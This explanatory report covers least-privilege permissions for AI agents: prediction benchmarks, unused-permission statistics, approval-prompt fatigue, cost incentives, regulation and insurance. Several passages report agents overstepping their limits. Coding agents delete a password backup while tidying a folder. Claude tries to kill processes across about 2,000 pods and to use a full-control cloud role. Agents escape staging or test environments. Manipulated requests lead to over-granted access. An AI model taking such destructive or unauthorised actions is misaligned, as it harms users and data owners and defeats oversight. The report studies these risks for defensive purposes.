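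Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for use in a real company: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed. No version met it. Replacing the small model with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 came close, at 11%, but gave 42% of tasks a permission they didn't need, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan thinks the main obstacle is that the permissions are too broad. A single permission to read databases covers both harmless and highly sensitive data, so even a perfect prediction of which permissions a task needs would grant too much.

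The fixed rules added nothing when the task model was working. They would matter if an attacker got past the task model, leaving only the department limits. In that case the rules reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both halves of a forbidden pair. A check at the moment of use would have allowed those 56, but Noyan has not tested one.

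All 600 requests were legitimate, so the evaluation shows how much access the system removes and not how well it resists an attacker.

AuthBench (a different benchmark from the one of the same name that Sharma and colleagues built for PAuth) asks a model to write the smallest sufficient set of permissions before a task begins. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that leading models both leave out access the task needs and include access it doesn't. A company therefore can't fix the problem by making the model stricter or more generous, because either change would make one of these errors more common. Anthropic uses a classifier to reduce the number of approvals its coding agent needs. The same paper reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 test actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

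Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. To find a colleague's phone number, for example, an agent might need access to either the company directory or the user's contacts, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. It found more than one minimal set for 3.2% of Google tasks and for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. When a task has several minimal sets, a benchmark that accepts only one could mark a sound choice as wrong.

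### What narrow credentials leave open

Many requests don't state their limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which four coding agents received a casual request to tidy up a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one was an old backup of passwords and keys. Three of the four agents deleted the backup. A credential limited to that folder would have allowed this, since tidying it requires permission to delete files there. A narrower credential would have had to name the two rubbish files, and identifying them was most of the work. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent could restate the task and ask the user to confirm it, which might have exposed the mistake.

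An attacker can also influence the request itself. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is honest, but Noyan warns that a manipulated task description will lead the model to grant too much. This could happen whenever the request contains someone else's words, as when an employee pastes in a supplier's email and asks the agent to deal with whatever it says. Limits that don't depend on the request, such as those set for a department or a whole organisation, still apply, but they are broader.

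Some attacks, such as the false claim about a discontinued product that misled shopping agents, need only the permissions the task requires. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot prevent this kind of manipulation, or attacks that only change the agent's text replies to its user.

Narrow permissions can also combine to give an agent broad access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, names limits on combined access as one of the two main unsolved problems, along with enforcement while the agent is running. Suppose a company's support agents each receive a credential for one customer's record, and together they handle 5,000 customers a day. If they all save notes in a shared folder, an agent that can read only that folder can learn about all 5,000. Parisel's analysis of combined permissions could reveal such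 a path before the agents start work, but it doesn't control what they do afterwards.

The elastic scheme covers part of this problem, because an agent's sub-agents share its budget and its record of risky properties. This sharing doesn't help when the agents belong to different owners, and Parkinson and colleagues list extending the scheme to such cases as an open question.

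## Why organisations grant broad access anyway

Long before they had AI agents, organisations were granting far more access than people used. Administrators grant too much because a colleague who lacks access and can't work soon tells them, while extra permissions sit unused and usually draw no complaint. Agents add another reason to grant access broadly, since they work faster than people can approve their actions.

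### Permissions nobody used

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, cited by Parkinson and colleagues, found that identities, meaning anything that can log in, used only 1% of their permissions. The report predates the common use of agents and draws on more than 500 assessments of accounts with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Among these identities, programs outnumbered people ten to one. More than half of the identities were "super admins" with access to everything, and more than 60% had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days.

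Microsoft was selling a product that finds and removes unused permissions, and the companies it assessed may not be typical. An unused permission can also be necessary, as when an engineer goes years without restoring a backup but still needs to be able to. Other editions of Microsoft's report use different measures but give similar results. In the *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of the permissions they held. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* covers 209 million identities and gives the share of permissions used as 2%.

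The other figure concerns GitHub workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically, for instance to test new code. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues examined 447,238 of them in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (2022) and judged 99.8% over-privileged, because they could write to the repository as well as read it. Few developers had chosen this, since GitHub gave workflows write access by default at the time. In 2023 it made read-only access the default for new repositories, so the share is probably lower now.

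Unused permissions are more dangerous when an agent holds them than when a person does. A clerk who could delete the customer database, but has never had a reason to learn how, will probably never delete it. An agent that hits an error may try whatever it can reach, as the one at PocketOS did.

An agent that borrows its user's credentials also inherits the permissions that the user never uses. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at Immuta, which sells data access controls, says he would first check whether an agent has its own identity or uses its user's. He thinks an agent deserves less trust than the person it works for, because it may use a permission in ways nobody considered when granting it.

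### Why approval prompts stop working

A company can leave a credential broad and have a person approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked this way by default, asking before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the source of the figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

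Most of those approvals are probably correct, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, such as preferring another design, but the rejections still show that people read plans. A plan comes up occasionally and describes what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt shows one command, which may be the sixtieth that day.

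Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous permission prompts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less at stake than a real developer, but they knew someone was evaluating them. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the people who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated check, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands. The exact rates may not carry over to other settings, but they would have to be very wrong for the prompts to look like a reliable safeguard.

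People stop paying attention to approval prompts because nearly every one they approve turns out to be safe. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day, spends ten seconds on each, and one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. She would see a dangerous command about every ten working days. If she caught them at the same rate as the testers, she would stop one about every 74 working days, after spending some 20 hours on prompts.

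Many users then turn the prompts off. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any command. Many more allow any Python program, which is nearly as broad because a program can do almost anything its user can. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed.

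Each such rule is a standing permission, created by someone who wanted fewer interruptions. A control that prompts for approval too often can therefore leave an agent with more access than one that rarely does.

Anthropic's automated check replaces the person's decision but does not narrow the agent's access. Examples from inside the company suggest that its own agents can reach a lot. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on shared machines) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. The check stopped both actions. Anthropic doesn't mention any limit on the agents' credentials that would have stopped them without the check, and it still advises people to review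 high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What waiting costs

Approval also takes time. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic study from October 2026, which found that Claude sessions at the company spend around 80% of their time "idly waiting for human input". Permission prompts account for only part of this, because sessions are also idle while users read results, decide what to ask next or go home for the night. A user running five other sessions loses little when one is idle.

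The figure does help to explain why the pressure to remove people grows as they do less of the work. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes, 80 of them spent waiting for people. Halving the wait cuts the total to 60 minutes, making the work about 1.7 times as fast. Removing the remaining 40 minutes of waiting cuts the total to 20, making it three times as fast again. Pistillo and colleagues base this reasoning on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about how the slowest part of a process limits its speed. They expect the pressure to be strongest among AI companies, which believe an early lead could last.

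Approval requests become more disruptive as agents work for longer. A developer who has to approve every step of a five-minute job loses little, because she would have been sitting there anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that she can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for approval. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel. Longer time horizons therefore also tend to widen access, because they give owners a reason to stop checking.

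### The firm's costs and everyone else's

Suppose broad access saves a firm €60,000 a year in delay and carries a 0.5% chance each year of a €20 million loss. The firm would bear €5 million of the loss, and its customers and other outsiders would bear the rest. The firm's expected cost is

0.5% × €5 million = €25,000,

which is less than the saving, so it grants the access. The expected cost to everyone together is

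0.5% × €20 million = €100,000,

which is more than the saving. Each year the firm comes out €35,000 ahead on average, while outsiders lose €75,000.

The numbers are invented, but a gap like this appears whenever some of the damage falls on others. When PocketOS lost its database, its clients had to face customers whose bookings had vanished.

The firm in the example would refuse broad access if it had to bear more than €12 million of the loss, since 0.5% of €12 million is €60,000. Liability law can raise the firm's share by letting the people harmed recover their losses. With full liability, the firm would face the whole expected loss of €100,000 and keep access narrow. But a firm can't pay more than it has. If its assets are worth €8 million, its expected cost is at most €40,000, so it would grant broad access even under full liability.

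Insurance can encourage or discourage broad access, depending on how it is priced. Suppose a policy covers €4 million of the firm's €5 million liability, and the premium is the same whatever the firm's agents can reach. Broad access now has an expected cost to the firm of €5,000, which makes it even more attractive than before. An insurer that charged for the extra risk would add about €20,000 to the premium and restore the original cost. It would have no reason to charge for the other €15 million in losses, because the firm isn't liable for them.

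Damage to its reputation adds to the firm's own loss if customers leave after an incident. In the example, the lost profit would have to exceed €7 million to change the decision. That is plausible for a bank, but less so for a firm whose customers have nowhere else to go or never learn who caused the harm.

Most firms won't learn the odds from experience. After ten years, 95% of the firms that made this choice would have had no loss and would have saved €600,000 each. But if 200 firms made it, in an average year they would save €12 million together and one of them would suffer the €20 million loss.

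Incentives can also differ within a firm, because the team that wants the agent benefits from its speed while someone else is held responsible for a breach. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president of the security company Illumio, says that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome. He says that if the firm names nobody, the responsibility falls to the security team by default.

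A firm could correct this by charging teams for the access they hold. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed pricing access to secret documents in tokens. One token would represent the risk of an average cleared employee reading one document on screen for one day, and riskier access would require more tokens. Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea through later schemes, in which employees could trade tokens or spend from a budget. The designers of one such scheme worried that the decisions would burden users, and that people would use up any remaining budget before it expired.

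Firms can also choose an intermediate option between broad access and approval of every step, such as credentials limited to the task. Suppose these credentials cost €20,000 a year in delay. The chance of a loss stays at 0.5%, but the possible loss falls to €2 million, of which the firm would bear €500,000.

| Access | Cost of delay | Firm's expected loss | Firm's total | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
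| Broad | €0 | €25,000 | €25,000 | €100,000 |
| Limited to the task | €20,000 | €2,500 | €22,500 | €30,000 |
| Narrow, with approval of every step | €60,000 | €0 | €60,000 | €60,000 |

(The last row assumes that approval prevents every loss, which Anthropic's experiment makes doubtful.)

The firm now limits the agent's access to what the task requires, without any change in the law. If the delay cost €25,000 instead of €20,000, the firm would go back to granting broad access. When the choice is this close, making narrow credentials slightly quicker to issue could do as much good as stricter liability, and is easier to achieve.

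### What organisations say they allow

Zorz's article, published in October 2026, reports an Illumio survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Illumio sells software that contains breaches by restricting which systems can connect to each other. The survey's emphasis on access fits that business, so it is safest to read the results with Illumio's commercial interest in mind.

| What respondents said | Share |
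|---|---|
| They let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year ago | 70% |
| They can see how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
| They can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| They deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards | 62% |
| They had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | about 75% |

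The first question measures a change, so it shows little about how much authority AI now has. A company would answer yes whether it let software reorder printer paper or let an agent rewrite its production database. A better guide to the risk is that roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent change a production environment, or run a security investigation, with nobody checking its work. "Warning sign" is also a loose term, but about a quarter of respondents reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported that an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have or started an unapproved action.

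While 84% of respondents say they can see what their AI is doing, only 49% say so when the question is more specific. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% of organisations have removed a human sign-off without being able to audit everything the agent then does. Those organisations would have trouble working out afterwards what went wrong.

Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked to name their two main controls, only a quarter chose defining explicitly what an agent may do, the lowest share for any option. Nandakumara says this is because nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made the agent useful, so organisations plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, and "that day rarely comes". He has a product to sell, but his account matches Microsoft's figures for ordinary software.

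Scott predicts that at least two large companies outside the AI sector will have a critical AI-related security or privacy incident within 18 months, because competition leads them to deploy agents before they have adequate safeguards. This is an opinion, and he doesn't define "critical".

### When broad access is reasonable

For many firms, broad access saves more than it costs, even after counting everyone's losses. If the worst loss in the example were €2 million instead of €20 million, the full expected cost would be €10,000 a year against a saving of €60,000, so requiring narrow access would waste money and protect very few people.

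Some tasks also require access that nobody can specify in advance. An engineer who asks an agent to find out why a website is down doesn't know whether the cause is in the program, the network settings or the database. If she knew, she would need the agent much less. If the outage costs €50,000 an hour and the agent waits 20 minutes for each of three access requests, the delay costs €50,000, which may be more than the expected loss it avoids. In Noyan's test, task-based limits blocked almost a quarter of legitimate requests, which suggests that such delays would be common if a company relied on software to predict what each task needs.

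Companies that let agents run without stopping often have people check the work only at the end. According to Anthropic, Adobe has agents build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning. Reviewing finished work probably suits people better than approving 200 commands, but it protects only against harm that can still be prevented or undone at that point, so it would not have protected PocketOS's database.

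The gains are hard to measure. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes than others. But keener developers may have been the first to turn it on, and more changes don't always mean more useful software.

Wide permissions do little harm when the things an agent can reach are worth little or are easy to restore. An agent can safely have full administrator rights in a sandbox, an isolated computer or program environment, if the sandbox holds only copies, contains no passwords and has no connection to anything else. Claude Code's auto mode similarly lets the agent edit files inside a project folder without review, because developers can inspect the changes and undo them.

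Sandboxes become less safe as they are made more useful. Anthropic describes them as demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and an agent that needs the internet or the host computer breaks the isolation. The agent at PocketOS reached production from a staging environment, and OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test. A highly capable agent can escape through a single weak point, and it takes skilled people to find that point before the agent does.

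### Binding rules

Most binding rules about access predate AI agents and don't mention them. The rules still apply, because the organisation must comply whether a person or a program uses the access.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to limit access to what legitimate and approved functions need. The EU's data protection regulation requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data that each purpose needs, and this duty covers both the amount of data and who can access it. The US government's catalogue of security controls includes least privilege for users and for programs acting on their behalf. Federal agencies have to follow the catalogue, but it is voluntary for private companies.

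Card networks impose a similar duty by contract. Businesses that handle card data have to meet the industry's security standard, which since March 2025 has required them to give software accounts only the privileges those accounts need to operate.

Under these rules, a firm can still argue that a general-purpose agent needs broad access because its job is general, and nobody may challenge this until something goes wrong. Regulators would also have to inspect a company's permission settings to find a breach, which is harder than reading its published policies.

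Rules about who is responsible may affect the decision more directly. Nandakumara says that regulators and courts have consistently held the organisation that deploys an agent accountable for what the agent does, and that financial regulators in the UK and Australia expect a named person to answer for AI outcomes. A manager whose career depends on the result has a reason to question an agent's access even when the firm's own calculations favour granting it. But he says most boards still don't ask who is responsible before an agent starts work.

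### Advice and insurance terms

Advice on agents is more specific than the law, but nobody has to follow it. An international scientific meeting on AI safety, held in Singapore in May 2026, led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Least privilege comes first, followed by traceable identity and auditability. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. They say the practices behind some principles are much better established than those behind others. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

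OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, included "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The list gives three causes: giving a system tools it doesn't need, giving those tools permissions they don't need, and letting the system take high-impact actions without approval. OWASP's list for agents, published in December 2025, includes the abuse of identities and privileges. Security teams and customers often use these lists as checklists, so a supplier may have to address the risks on them to win a contract, even though no law refers to them.

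Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on agent identities has a similar status. It may carry extra weight because Microsoft also supplies the login systems that many organisations would use to follow it.

Insurers can make security advice a condition of cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy, claiming that a customer hit by ransomware had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to give up the policy. An insurer that asked whether a firm's agents hold standing administrator rights could likewise go to court to cancel the policy if the answer was false.

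Some insurers may prefer not to cover AI at all. Verisk writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026, its new optional clauses took effect, letting insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. In the worked example, a firm that lost its cover would again face its full €25,000, which is still less than the €60,000 it saves. An exclusion may leave the people harmed worse off, because they could recover only what the firm itself can pay.
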